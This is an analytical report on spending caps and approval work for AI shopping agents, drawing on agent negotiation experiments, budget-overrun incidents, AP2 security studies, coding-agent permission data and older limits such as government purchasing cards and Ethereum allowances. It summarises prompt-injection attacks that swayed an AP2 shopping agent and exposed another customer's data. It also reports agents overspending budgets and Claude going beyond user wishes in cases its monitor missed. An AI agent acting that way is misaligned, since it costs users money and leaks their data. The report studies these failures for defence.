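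Some buyer agents accepted deals they could not afford, and some paid more than the retail price. Buyers with large budgets settled more readily and won smaller discounts on the same products than buyers with small budgets, so a generous budget can cost the user money even when the agent stays within it. The models were older ones, including GPT-3.5, and current agents may well follow a budget more reliably.

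An agent can't negotiate at a supermarket with fixed prices. Where prices are negotiable, the household could tell the agent to aim for $60 and have the bank enforce a cap of $100. This is an inference from Zhu and colleagues' results and would need its own test.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods for real money on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees during one week in December 2025. Each employee had a budget of $100. Each agent worked from an interview of less than ten minutes about what its employee wanted to buy and sell. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, without asking anyone for approval.

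One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already had. Any cap that allowed a snowboard he wanted would have allowed this one too. Another employee let her agent spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3, which was odd but within its instructions. A third agent, advertising for a bicycle, said it could spend up to $100. Sellers who know an agent's limit can ask for the full amount, which is a further reason to keep the true maximum out of its instructions when it has to bargain.

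Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which it gave some people a weaker model without telling them. Buyers with the stronger model paid $2.45 less on average for the same item, and the mean price in these markets was about $20. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger model did. The household might therefore read its statement every month and never notice that its agent was overpaying.

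The main findings are about prices and satisfaction, so they don't show how often agents strayed from instructions. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues and had little reason to cheat one another, unlike the dishonest sellers in Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

### Sixty-three budget overruns

Most records of overspending concern the computing an agent uses, because agents have been running up those bills for longer than they have been making purchases. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026. Khan searched the fault reports of 21 popular agent projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept those that described a loss, a specific failure or a developer's admission of the problem. The full catalogue has 110 entries, including 47 missing features, requests and borderline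 cases.

The most common cause, in 27 of the 110 entries, was software that kept retrying a failed step and paid each time. In another 22, the user could not see the costs properly. In 12 entries the software had no working budget control, and in 11 the trouble arose when one agent passed work to others. The remaining 38 had more technical causes, such as requests that grew longer with every step. The order of the causes is tentative because a second person who sorted the entries independently agreed well with Khan on the type of report, but only moderately on the cause.

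One user lost about $2,150, the largest documented loss. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These sums are small for a company but would be large for a household with a monthly budget of $1,000.

The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents overspend. That would require a count of all runs, including those without problems, and Khan searched for failures. Some failures are also missing, because companies that sell closed products seldom publish their faults and some users never report a loss. Khan found no case in which someone stopped an overrun before a user paid, but this is weak evidence about how well caps work, because a successful cap leaves no overrun to report. As a check, Khan examined 20 of the most popular projects, chosen without regard to budget problems, and found relevant reports in 12. That is a share of projects, not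 runs, and one heavily used project could account for thousands of harmless runs.

Khan also tested caps directly, with an agent stuck in a retry loop. Controls that limited the number of steps worked poorly as spending limits, overshooting a cap of about half a cent by as much as 1,395%. Controls that checked spending after each call let one excessive call through. Software that checked before each call kept spending within the cap, but the standard version had to set aside four to six times the actual cost because the price wasn't known in advance.

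In another test, several agents drew on one budget at the same time. They overspent in all 30 runs when the counter was carelessly written and in none when it was properly protected. Khan built the software that performed best in these tests, but acknowledges that a four-line counter did equally well when only one agent was spending. A developer therefore doesn't need a special product to enforce a simple cap.

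### Two security studies of AP2

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tried to mislead a shopping agent that used signed mandates. They built the agent on AP2 with one model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, and ran ten trials in each condition, using invented data and a single request for basketball shoes. Prompt injection changed the agent's top recommendation in all ten trials of one test. In another test, the agent exposed a different customer's data in two of ten trials.

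Two exposures in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The study used the procedure in which the user is present and approves the purchase, and it measured recommendations instead of completed payments. It therefore didn't test standing mandates or whether a cap would have reduced the damage.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 of AP2, which covers purchases made in the user's absence. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high in at least one of five system configurations. They found no complete public deployment, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight on it. This shows that the attacks are possible in a system built to AP2's design, but a real company might have further safeguards.

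The ratings describe how serious a threat would be without safeguards, not how often it would occur. On a scale of 0 to 10, manipulating the information an agent receives before anyone signs scored 7.2. Repeated use of a valid mandate scored 6.3 with one agent and 6.7 with several, just below the 7.0 threshold for a high rating. The gap is small and depends on the researchers' judgement. Still, a total budget would limit the loss from repeated use of a mandate, but it can't correct bad information.

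Both studies conclude that valid signatures don't show that a purchase matches the user's wishes. Aviv and colleagues require shops and payment companies to enforce the signed conditions, but don't assume that those conditions express what the user meant. A misled agent could buy poor-quality shoes for $95 under a $100 cap, and every signature would be genuine. The records might make a refund harder to get, because they would show that the household had authorised that kind of purchase.

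### Which failures a cap stops

A cap's effect depends on whether the failure is overspending or something else that happens to involve a payment. The table assumes that software checks every payment before it goes through and keeps one complete record.

| Failure | Effect of the cap | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds up a basket wrongly and goes over budget | Contains it: the payment fails | The household still needs its groceries |
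| The agent repeats a purchase in a loop | Contains it: payments stop when the budget runs out | The money already spent |
| The agent accepts a bad price | Makes it smaller: the price can't exceed the cap | Overpayment below the cap, which a loose budget may encourage |
| Planted text changes the agent's choice | Makes it smaller: the wrong product can't cost more than the cap | Any wrong product the household could have afforded |
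| The agent buys something the household already owns | None, if the cap allows that product at all | The full price, unless the shop gives a refund |
| The agent reveals personal data | None | All the harm |
| The agent buys part of a set | None, and a cap may cause this failure | Goods that are little use by themselves |

Lowering a cap reduces the losses in the third and fourth rows but also blocks more purchases the household wants. Both effects appeared in the coding experiment, with much less waste and fewer completed tasks. A cap slightly above the household's largest ordinary order would probably protect it with the least disruption. A $100 cap prevents a $900 mistake, while lowering the cap to $75 saves at most another $25 on each purchase and may send several good orders a month back for approval.

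The cases in the last three rows need other controls. Software could compare a proposed purchase with past orders before paying. That check might have caught the second snowboard if its owner had bought the first through the same account. Personal data needs its own access rules, enforced outside the model, because an agent can reveal a home address without spending anything.

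## Usage data: how much approval work standing limits remove

Approval work consists of confirming payments, waiting for confirmations, setting limits, handling payments that fall outside them, and reading statements. A standing mandate removes much of the confirming and waiting but adds to the rest. For example, when a cap stops a good order, somebody has to spend a few minutes on it, which reduces the time the cap saves overall.

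### A worked example

In an example with illustrative figures, a household makes 60 purchases a month through its agent, and a parent takes 45 seconds to confirm each one. The household then sets limits that let 85% of the purchases go through without confirmation.

| Work in a month | Approving every purchase | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Routine confirmations | 45 minutes | None |
| Nine exceptions at 45 seconds each | None | 6.75 minutes |
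| Reading the statement | None | 5 minutes |
| A ten-minute set-up, spread over six months | None | 1.7 minutes |
| Total | 45 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

The household saves about 70% of its time. The limits remove 85% of the confirmations, but they also create 6.7 minutes of new work.

For other cases, let *n* be the number of purchases a month, *t* the minutes each confirmation takes, *e* the share of purchases that become exceptions, *r* the monthly review time and *s* the monthly share of the set-up time. The fraction of time saved is then

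saving = 1 − *e* − (*r* + *s*) / (*n* × *t*).

The table keeps the same times for confirmation, review and set-up.

| Purchases a month | 5% exceptions | 15% exceptions | 30% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21% | 11% | −4% |
| 30 | 65% | 55% | 40% |
| 60 | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| 200 | 91% | 81% | 66% |

The household with three shops and 12 orders a month saves only about a minute at a 15% exception rate. At 30%, it spends more time managing its limits than it would have spent approving every order.

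Exceptions may also take longer than routine confirmations, because someone has to find out which rule stopped the payment. If each of the nine exceptions in the 60-purchase example takes three minutes, the saving falls to 25%, and at about four and a quarter minutes each there is no saving.

Review time can change the result in either direction. For a household that would read its statements anyway, those five minutes aren't extra work, and the saving rises to 81%. The table also assumes that reading 200 payments takes no longer than reading 12. If each payment took five seconds to read, the savings with 15% exceptions would be 55% for 12 purchases and 73% for 200.

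Waiting time is counted separately from approval work, because nobody is working while an order sits in a queue. If each confirmation takes two hours to arrive, 60 orders wait a combined 120 hours, while nine exceptions wait 18, a reduction of the full 85%. A household that has run out of nappies may value the reduced waiting more than the half hour it saves on confirmations.

### Most of the payments, less of the money

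A cap can cover most payments but a much smaller share of spending. If the busy household makes 51 purchases of $20 and nine of $200, a $100 per-payment cap covers 85% of the payments and 36% of the spending.

British government purchasing cards let officials make small purchases within preset limits. According to the National Audit Office's *The Government Procurement Card* (2012), 16 departments made 588,915 card payments in 2010–11, and 94% of them were under £500. The departments spent about £84.5 million using the cards. The other 6% of payments were for at least £500 each, so they came to at least £17.7 million. A £500 cap would therefore have covered 94% of payments but no more than about 79% of the money. The true share was probably lower, because some purchases cost far more than £500.

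According to the same audit, US government cards handled about 100 million payments a year worth over $30 billion. Payments of $10,000 or more made up 13% of the spending but at most about 0.4% of the payments.

Both sets of figures leave out purchases that weren't made by card. In Britain, cards accounted for only 0.75% of central government's procurement spending. A company that reports how many purchases its agents make unattended should therefore also report what share of its spending those purchases represent.

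The household's nine confirmations cover 64% of its spending. This can be useful because the parent's attention goes to the payments where a mistake would cost most.

### What agent payment companies have measured

There appear to be no public figures on unattended payments, refused payments or changed limits for the agent payment products of Visa, Mastercard, OpenAI, Mercury, Rain or Walmart, though the companies probably log much of this.

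There may be little usage to measure yet. Mastercard's *Encoding trust*, published in May 2026, cites an outside source that puts purchases involving agents at 0.4% of global e-commerce by volume and 0.2% by value. If volume means the number of purchases, the average agent purchase is worth about half as much as the average online purchase. Mastercard also says current systems mostly leave payment approval to a person, so unattended purchases should make up an even smaller share.

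Companies that publish data should show how carefully people review payments, as well as how often they approve them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which sets out evidence for judging how autonomous a financial agent is, recommends recording how long approvals take and how many proposals people edit or reject. It also recommends testing whether reviewers notice deliberately incorrect proposals, while software blocks those actions before they can do harm. If people approve everything without looking, the agent has more autonomy in practice than it has under the company's policy.

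### How people answer a coding agent's requests

The most comparable usage data come from coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code has traditionally asked permission before it edits files or runs commands, much as a shopping agent might ask before it pays. But a coding agent asks far more often, and a developer can undo many of its actions more easily than a household can return groceries.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. The two figures may cover different users and versions, so they don't establish a trend.

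Such a high rate could mean that nearly all the requests are harmless or that people approve them without reading. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

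The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care with their own money. A household that confirms two purchases a day is also less likely to approve out of habit than someone answering 50 requests in one sitting. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it was introducing an automated check to replace these requests, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. But even the testers who had seen few requests missed most of the dangerous commands, so confirming every payment by hand may protect a household less than it expects.

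Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some users presumably reject a plan because they want changes, not because they see a danger. Even so, a household might review one proposed shopping list for the week more carefully than a dozen separate baskets.

Any estimate of time saved should include the time spent on returns, which the calculation leaves out. If the busy household would have rejected 3% of the 51 purchases that now go through unattended, it receives about one and a half unwanted purchases a month, and returning them would use up all the time saved if each return took about 21 minutes. The 3% comes from coding requests, however, which are a poor guide to the true rejection rate for groceries.

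### Preset boundaries and their upkeep

Sandboxing is Claude Code's closest parallel to a standing mandate. The user chooses which folders the agent may change and which internet addresses it may reach. The operating system enforces these boundaries, and the agent can run commands freely within them. If the agent tries to cross them, the user gets an immediate notification and can allow or refuse the attempt.

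Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. If the busy household's limits removed 84% of its confirmations, it would save about 69% of its approval time after exceptions, review and set-up. The match with the worked example is a coincidence. Anthropic counted requests rather than minutes, and its engineers are probably better than most people at setting up these boundaries.

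Upkeep may also take more than ten minutes every six months. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. The household has to do similar work whenever it wants to add a shop or a seller changes its payment details.

Users can avoid that work by writing very broad rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. If these percentages refer to all active users, as they seem to, nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection. A household would avoid confirmations in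 the same way if it put a whole marketplace on its allowlist to reach one seller.

Auto mode, Anthropic's newer alternative, uses another language model to check each action that the fixed rules don't settle. In tests on 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, the busy household would have a purchase wrongly blocked about once every four months. A faster first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of the actions, or about five purchases a month for the household. The more careful second check removed most of those false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

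Those tests suggest that letting software judge can cause fewer interruptions than a fixed limit, but without the limit's certainty. A household could use both, with the bank enforcing the cap and a model checking smaller purchases for anything unusual.

Anthropic also found that team and enterprise customers using auto mode submitted about 25% more finished code changes for review. Less waiting may explain part of this difference, but the customers who adopted auto mode may already have been the most active.

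### More experience, fewer confirmations

In a February 2026 Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki.

Growing trust is one explanation. Another, which Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (republished by The Greek Courier, 2026), is that Claude Code required approval by default and some people took a while to change the setting. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged nearly five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Separating these explanations would require following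 the same people over time.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user. Some of the time experienced users saved by approving fewer actions in advance may therefore have gone into watching the agent.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users corrected Claude after it had finished a turn more often than they interrupted it. Correcting mistakes afterwards works well for code that a developer can revise, but it would save less time in shopping, where a mistake noticed after payment means arranging a refund.

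Data from after August 2026 will be harder to interpret, because on 14 August Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced plans to extend the default to most Claude apps. An increase in unattended sessions could now come from Anthropic's choice of settings rather than users' decisions.

### What purchasing cards saved

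Company purchasing cards have a longer track record than AI agents. They let employees buy within limits, with much of the checking done afterward. Before these cards, each order might require a manager's approval, a purchase order, an invoice and a separate payment.

American surveys report large savings from the cards. The Journal of Accountancy reported on a survey, funded by the accountants' association AICPA, of companies that used them. American City & County's *Are You Leaving Money on the Table?* cites a 2010 survey of more than 1,900 users by RPMG Research. PYMNTS reports estimates by the researchers Gupta and Palmer. U.S. Bank, which sells these cards, quotes a 2022 RPMG survey on virtual cards.

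| Source | Older method | Card | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Accountancy | $91 | $15 | 84% |
| American City & County | $93 | $22 | 76% |
| PYMNTS | $89.99 | $20.14 | 78% |
| U.S. Bank, virtual card instead of cheque | $38 | $13 | 66% |

Palmer and colleagues report estimates that US government agencies saved $54 to $92 per purchase. But most of these estimates compare cards with paper-based or other older processes, and purchase orders have since become cheaper. *How Efficient Is Your Procurement Process?* (2026), from the benchmarking organisation APQC, reports that organisations spend from about $14 to more than $54 on each purchase order. The two measures may not cover exactly the same steps, but an organisation near the lower figure could hardly save $70 by switching to cards.

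The National Audit Office found the same problem in Britain, where departments still justified their cards with a 1998 KPMG estimate of £28 saved per purchase. When the auditors costed typical purchases at the Ministry of Justice, they found that buying by card was only about £5, or 35%, cheaper than ordering from an online catalogue.

The audit includes a diagram with the cost of each step. The table groups those costs to match the published totals.

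| Step | Catalogue | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the order | £7.47 | £5.53 |
| Approval before the purchase | £3.19 | None |
| Checking afterwards | £0.43 | £1.54 |
| Central processing | £2.32 | £1.62 |
| Total | £13.41 | £8.69 |

The card cut the cost of prior approval by £3.19 but added £1.11 of checking afterwards, which offset about a third of that saving. The remaining £2.64 of the total saving came from cheaper ordering and processing. A shopping agent may already do that work, in which case this part of the saving would not come from the spending limit.

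The comparison is only a rough guide to approval costs. It used ministry staff's estimates of the time involved, and it compared card purchases of building materials and stationery with catalogue orders for hire cars. In its methodology, the National Audit Office describes the exercise as illustrative and not meant to be extrapolated across government.

Review can also take little time because nobody is doing it properly. The auditors found a large backlog of unapproved transactions in at least one department, and missing receipts and limited review procedures elsewhere. At the Ministry of Defence, monthly checks covered between 5% and 100% of an approver's cardholders. The busy household could likewise save another five minutes a month by ignoring its statement, but it might then notice an agent's mistakes much later.

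Companies in the Journal of Accountancy survey also reported that cards shortened the time an order took, which was ordinarily 9.1 days. For a company waiting on a replacement part, the shorter delay could be worth more than the paperwork saved. A standing limit would save a household's agent less time, because people can usually answer a phone notification within hours.

### Stated willingness and observed use

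In *Encoding trust*, Mastercard reports that 9% of consumers were open to autonomous purchasing, described as "AI purchases independently with guardrails set by the consumer". This description is close to a standing mandate. The sample was 26,000 people in 16 countries, and the footnote credits research by the consultancy Accenture. Mastercard's summary also cites the research firm Gartner as finding that one in ten people were willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously.

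Mastercard sells payment services for agents, so it has a reason to present distrust as a problem that better payment controls could fix. But it would gain little by understating demand, which makes the low figure more believable. The word "guardrails" is vague, and people might answer differently if the question specified a $100 cap, three familiar shops and the right to a refund.

In the survey that Talk Business & Politics reported, 67% of respondents would require human review above a certain amount. The question didn't establish whether they would let an agent make smaller purchases alone, as a standing mandate would allow, or would want to approve those too.

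The 9% is hard to compare with the 0.4% of purchases that involve agents because it is a share of people. Both figures could be right, since agents would account for about 0.45% of purchases if 9% of shoppers used an agent for one online purchase in 20 and shopped as often as everyone else. But the 0.4% includes purchases that people approved themselves, so it doesn't show how many of the willing 9% have given an agent permission to pay alone.

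Claude Code users had gone much further. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about a type of command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Developers are more comfortable with software than most shoppers, and they can often undo its mistakes. They had also experienced the interruptions, whereas someone answering a survey about a future shopping agent has to imagine them. ChatGPT Wallet could be a better comparison once OpenAI adds its planned spending limits, if the company publishes how many users turn them on and how many of their payments then go through without approval.

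## The history of earlier spending limits: which were raised and which were not

Standing mandates for shopping agents haven't existed long enough to show whether people loosen them over the years. Extending the AP2 specification to purchases made in the user's absence widened what a mandate could authorise, but didn't change anybody's cap. Three older limits on delegated spending have longer, well-documented records: India's ceiling on recurring payments, the US government's threshold for small purchases, and the allowances that Ethereum users grant to apps.

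Raising a spending limit lets an agent buy more only if the increase exceeds inflation. At 3% inflation, a $100 grocery cap has to rise to about $116 after five years to cover the same groceries.

### India's ceiling on recurring payments

Under an Indian e-mandate, a customer passes an extra security check once, such as entering a one-time password. The merchant can then collect payments without the customer repeating the check, as long as each payment is below a ceiling set by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. This resembles a standing mandate, except that the merchant, rather than an agent, starts each payment. The Reserve Bank's *Digital Payments* (2026) traces the rules to an August 2019 circular on cards. A January 2020 circular covered UPI, India's system for instant payments between bank accounts.

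| Date | Ceiling for one payment without a fresh check | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Before 16 June 2022 | ₹5,000 | The Reserve Bank had given companies until 30 September 2021 to comply fully |
| 16 June 2022 | ₹15,000 | Requests to allow larger payments, and customer convenience |
| 12 December 2023 | ₹100,000 for mutual funds, insurance premiums and credit-card bills; ₹15,000 for everything else | A policy statement four days earlier |
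| 21 April 2026 | No change to either amount | A single set of rules replaced eight earlier sets of instructions |

Inc42's *RBI Increases E-Mandate Limit For Recurring Payments To INR 15,000* reports that "stakeholders" had asked for a higher limit for subscriptions, insurance premiums and education fees. The article doesn't name them, but those are bills that merchants and insurers send. The Reserve Bank also pointed to more than 62.5 million registered mandates. That number is good evidence of demand, but it is weak evidence that the mandates were safe because it doesn't show how many payments were disputed or mistaken.

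According to Khaitan & Co's *RBI enhances transaction limits for processing of e mandates for recurring transactions*, the central bank raised the ceiling after reviewing how the framework was working and what protections customers had. The review had little evidence to draw on, since the ceiling tripled less than nine months after the deadline for full compliance. Prices in India rose far less in that time, so the limit increased in real terms.

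The 2023 increase was larger but narrower. The Reserve Bank of India's *Processing of e-mandates for recurring transactions* raised the ceiling almost sevenfold, but only for three kinds of payment. Insurance premiums, one of the three, had been among the requests in 2022, as had education fees, which stayed under the lower ceiling. All three categories involve financial companies, and money in a mutual fund still belongs to the customer, so a wrong payment may be easier to correct there than at an online shop. That would be a sensible reason for the distinction, but a desire to make large regular bills easier to pay would explain it equally well.

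The general ceiling has stayed at ₹15,000 since 2022. If prices rose by an illustrative 5% a year, the ceiling lost about 17% of its buying power by April 2026. A limit can therefore become stricter without being changed, just as a household's $100 cap would slowly start to block ordinary baskets.

The 2026 rules may nevertheless let some permissions last longer. After feedback, the Reserve Bank of India added a clause that lets existing mandates carry over when a bank replaces a customer's card. This saves customers from registering every bill again, but it also lets forgotten subscriptions continue when they might otherwise have ended with the old card.

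Several protections apply to payments of any size. Every mandate needs a validity period, and the customer must pass the extra check again to change or withdraw it. The bank must announce each payment at least 24 hours ahead, with the merchant's name and the amount, and let the customer refuse that payment or cancel the whole mandate. Automatic top-ups for road-toll tags and transit cards need no advance notice. A day's warning is no problem for a monthly insurance premium, but it would stop a household's agent from ordering ingredients at four in the afternoon for that evening's dinner.

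The rules also have gaps. The section headed "Transaction limits and velocity check" caps single payments but not their number or total. Under another clause, mandated payments "shall not be subject to any other limits / controls set by the customer". A customer can still set a maximum when registering a mandate for varying amounts, but the clause seems to mean that a general spending limit on the card won't stop a mandated payment. Someone relying on a ₹20,000 card limit could then be charged more than that across several mandates.

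### The federal micro-purchase threshold

US federal staff may use simplified procedures for purchases below the micro-purchase threshold, and they often pay with a government card. The official *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* records every change since 1994. The last column of the table below converts each threshold to April 2025 dollars using the US consumer price index for all urban consumers, which the government also uses to adjust the threshold.

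| Effective date | Threshold | Price index | Value in April 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 1994 | $2,500 | 149.7 | $5,360 |
| 28 September 2006 | $3,000 | 202.9 | $4,740 |
| 1 October 2015 | $3,500 | 237.8 | $4,720 |
| 31 August 2020 | $10,000 | 259.9 | $12,340 |
| 1 October 2025 | $15,000 | 320.8 (April 2025) | $15,000 |

The threshold is now six times its original dollar amount but only about 2.8 times its original value after inflation. Its real value fell over the first 25 years because the increases of 2006 and 2015 didn't keep up with prices. By August 2020, the $3,500 threshold bought about 19% less than $2,500 had in 1994, so staff could buy less without extra paperwork even though the dollar limit had risen.

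The widening came almost entirely from the 2020 change, which multiplied the threshold by 2.9. Congress had set the $10,000 figure in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018, and the 2020 rule added it to the procurement regulations. The regular inflation review led to a separate rule, which took effect a month later.

A 2004 law requires regulators to adjust such thresholds for inflation every five years. The regulators present the 2025 increase as one of these adjustments, and the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) says the rule is intended to "maintain the status quo". But the threshold rose by 50%, while prices had risen by about 23% since August 2020. Rounding probably explains part of the difference, because these thresholds move in large steps. Another threshold, of $15 million, narrowly missed qualifying for an increase in the same review, so it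 stayed the same. A limit adjusted this way can fall behind prices for years and then overshoot them.

Thirty-three people and organisations commented on the proposal. Many supported it, and many wanted Congress to go further and set the threshold at $25,000, which the regulators said was outside the scope of the rule. The published summary of the comments includes fears that small businesses would lose work, but none that staff would misuse the extra freedom. Misuse may be rare, or the people who would have worried about it may, unlike suppliers, have had no reason to read a notice about procurement thresholds.

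From 2022 to 2024, agencies recorded an average of about 562,000 awards a year of $10,000 or less. Another 49,000 a year fell between $10,000 and $15,000, so the new threshold covers about 9% more awards. Those awards were worth between $490 million and $740 million a year in total. The effect on card payments is harder to judge because this count must leave out nearly all of the roughly 100 million payments made by government card each year.

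Agencies also earn refunds on card spending. GAO (2025), Congress's auditor, reports refunds of $488 million on $37 billion of eligible spending in fiscal year 2023, or about 1.3%. There is no evidence that these refunds influenced the threshold, but they give the principal, and not only the card company, a reason to want more card spending.

### Exceptions that grew and exceptions that stayed put

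The general threshold leaves out a good deal of what happened, because the rules have separate limits for emergencies, construction and some services.

In August 2002, a rule titled "Temporary Emergency Procurement Authority" allowed the Department of Defense to spend up to $15,000 per purchase, six times the general threshold, to defend against terrorism or a biological or chemical attack. By February 2004, the higher amount applied to other agencies. In 2019, the qualifying purposes expanded to include recovery from cyberattacks, foreign disaster relief, and responses to domestic emergencies and major disasters.

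The emergency limit has not grown in real terms. The 2002 limit of $15,000 equals about $26,600 in April 2025 dollars, and the present domestic limit is $25,000. The exception widened because more situations qualified for it. The household's agent could gain spending power the same way if the household allowed it $300 "for emergencies" and then gradually counted birthdays and school trips as emergencies.

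Since 2020, the rules have also let the head of an agency approve a higher threshold for universities and certain research organisations. The decision may rest on clean audits, an internal risk assessment, or state law. Clean audits are a better basis for trust than a run of purchases without complaints, because somebody has checked the records. But any one of the three grounds can be enough, including the organisation's own risk assessment.

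The limits for construction work and services that fall under federal wage and labour laws have not risen with inflation. The construction limit has been $2,000 since at least 2002, and by April 2025 it had lost 44% of its value. The limit for services under the labour-standards law has been $2,500 since 1994 and had lost 53%. Several commenters asked for increases in 2025, but the regulators replied that they had no power to grant them because the law on inflation adjustments specifically excludes both limits.

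These are the most durable limits in the American record. Unlike the others, they protect people outside the transaction, the workers whose pay the labour laws cover, and the officials who hear complaints about inconvenience can't change them. A household's cap has neither feature, and the person who finds it annoying can usually raise it from a phone.

### The card cuts of early 2025

Federal limits also fell sharply. In February 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's card programme, announced that it had reduced all its own cardholders' limits to $1 and had asked the heads of 15 other agencies to cut their card limits and the number of cards in use. A $1 limit leaves the account open but makes the card useless for almost any purchase. GSA (2025) called this a "commonly used risk mitigation best practice" and mentioned fraud, waste and abuse, but gave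 no figure for losses on the cards.

Other agencies followed within days. According to an internal email, the limits on the Interior Department's purchase and travel cards would fall to $1 on 25 February, or later for employees already travelling (PEER, *E-mail Regarding GSA Freeze Directive Relayed to National Park Units*, 2025). A memo obtained by Federal News Network asked the Department of Veterans Affairs to make the same cut, with a few narrow exceptions (*VA gets GSA request to slash total number of employees*, 2025).

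On 26 February the president signed an order that froze employees' cards across the government for 30 days. The Federal Register's *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025) states that the order is meant to make spending transparent and employees accountable to the public. According to *Pentagon Caps Civilians' Government Charge Cards at $1* (2025), a Defense Department memo then applied a $1 limit to cards that staff normally used for anything from office supplies to items costing $10,000.

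The freeze interrupted useful work along with any waste. Fortune (2025) reported that the Army could not pay genealogists to trace missing soldiers' relatives, whose DNA can help identify remains. The Army's personnel command asked for an exception and later got one. GSA had set up a process to review its own urgent purchases, in effect replacing a standing limit with approval of each purchase.

The order's freeze ended on 28 March, but GSA's *Guidance on the Charge Card Freeze* (2025) told agencies to keep reducing their cards to the minimum they needed. From August, agencies had to report each month how many of their cards had limits above $1. GSA withdrew the guidance in January 2026.

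While agencies were filing those reports, the micro-purchase threshold rose to $15,000. The threshold determines which purchases qualify for simplified procedures, the card limit determines what one employee's card can pay for, and the stricter of the two applies. An employee with a card limited to $1 therefore couldn't spend more after the threshold rose, though someone who studied only the threshold would conclude that federal spending limits became looser in 2025.

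It is unclear whether the cuts prevented misuse. An April 2026 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2026) found that the Social Security Administration reported no card misuse for fiscal year 2025. But during that year the agency had failed to file its regular violation reports, one of the checks that would show whether the cuts worked. It attributed this to the reorganisation of its card programme after the president's order, and submitted a report only in March 2026, during the audit.

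### Ethereum allowances, where most people set no limit

A token allowance on Ethereum can be any amount, but in practice the app that will spend the tokens fills it in. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examined every approval on Ethereum up to July 2021 and found that 15.2 million of 25.4 million, or 60%, were unlimited.

The true share was probably higher, because Wang and colleagues counted an approval as unlimited only if it equalled the largest number the software can store or the token's entire supply. Another 23% of approvals were for more tokens than any user could ever own. Including these, about 83% of approvals had no practical limit.

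Unlimited allowances spared users a fee and a wait for each new approval. All 22 apps in the study requested an unlimited allowance by default, and only two let users change the amount on the app's own screen. Two others, Curve and Yearn, showed the amount the user meant to spend but then prepared an unlimited approval.

Uniswap, a token exchange, received about 8.4 million unlimited approvals through a single contract, or 55% of all unlimited approvals in the study. Without that contract, the unlimited share of approvals drops from 60% to about 42%. A large part of the unlimited approvals therefore came from one company's default setting rather than from users' separate decisions to accept unlimited risk.

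People also rarely took permissions back. Only 1.8% of approvals cancelled one by setting its allowance to zero. Just 0.2% of the nearly 1.5 million behaviour patterns the researchers could classify followed the safe practice of approving what was needed and spending it promptly.

Wang and colleagues list four thefts through token approvals between 2020 and January 2022 that together cost users about $180 million, most of it in an attack on the website of an app called Badger. Unlimited allowances let thieves take everything a user held in the approved token, including any received later, though the allowances did not cause the attacks.

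Wallet developers can make smaller allowances easier to set, because the wallet shows the app's request before the user signs it. When Wang and colleagues tested nine popular wallets, three (MetaMask, imToken and Argent) let the user lower the requested amount. The user still had to notice the number, choose a better one and pay another fee when the smaller allowance ran out. This puts the work on the person least able to judge the app, but it does let them refuse the default.

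Warnings help less reliably. *WalletProbe* (2025), a study of browser-extension wallets, found 29 whose approval warnings disappeared when an app phrased its request differently. Twenty showed a warning for one command that grants unlimited access but not for another with the same effect. The study also counted 1,146,213 unlimited approvals on Ethereum between April 2024 and April 2025, or about 3,100 a day. Without the total number of approvals in that year, nobody can tell whether the unlimited share has fallen since 2021, but people clearly still grant unlimited approvals despite the thefts.

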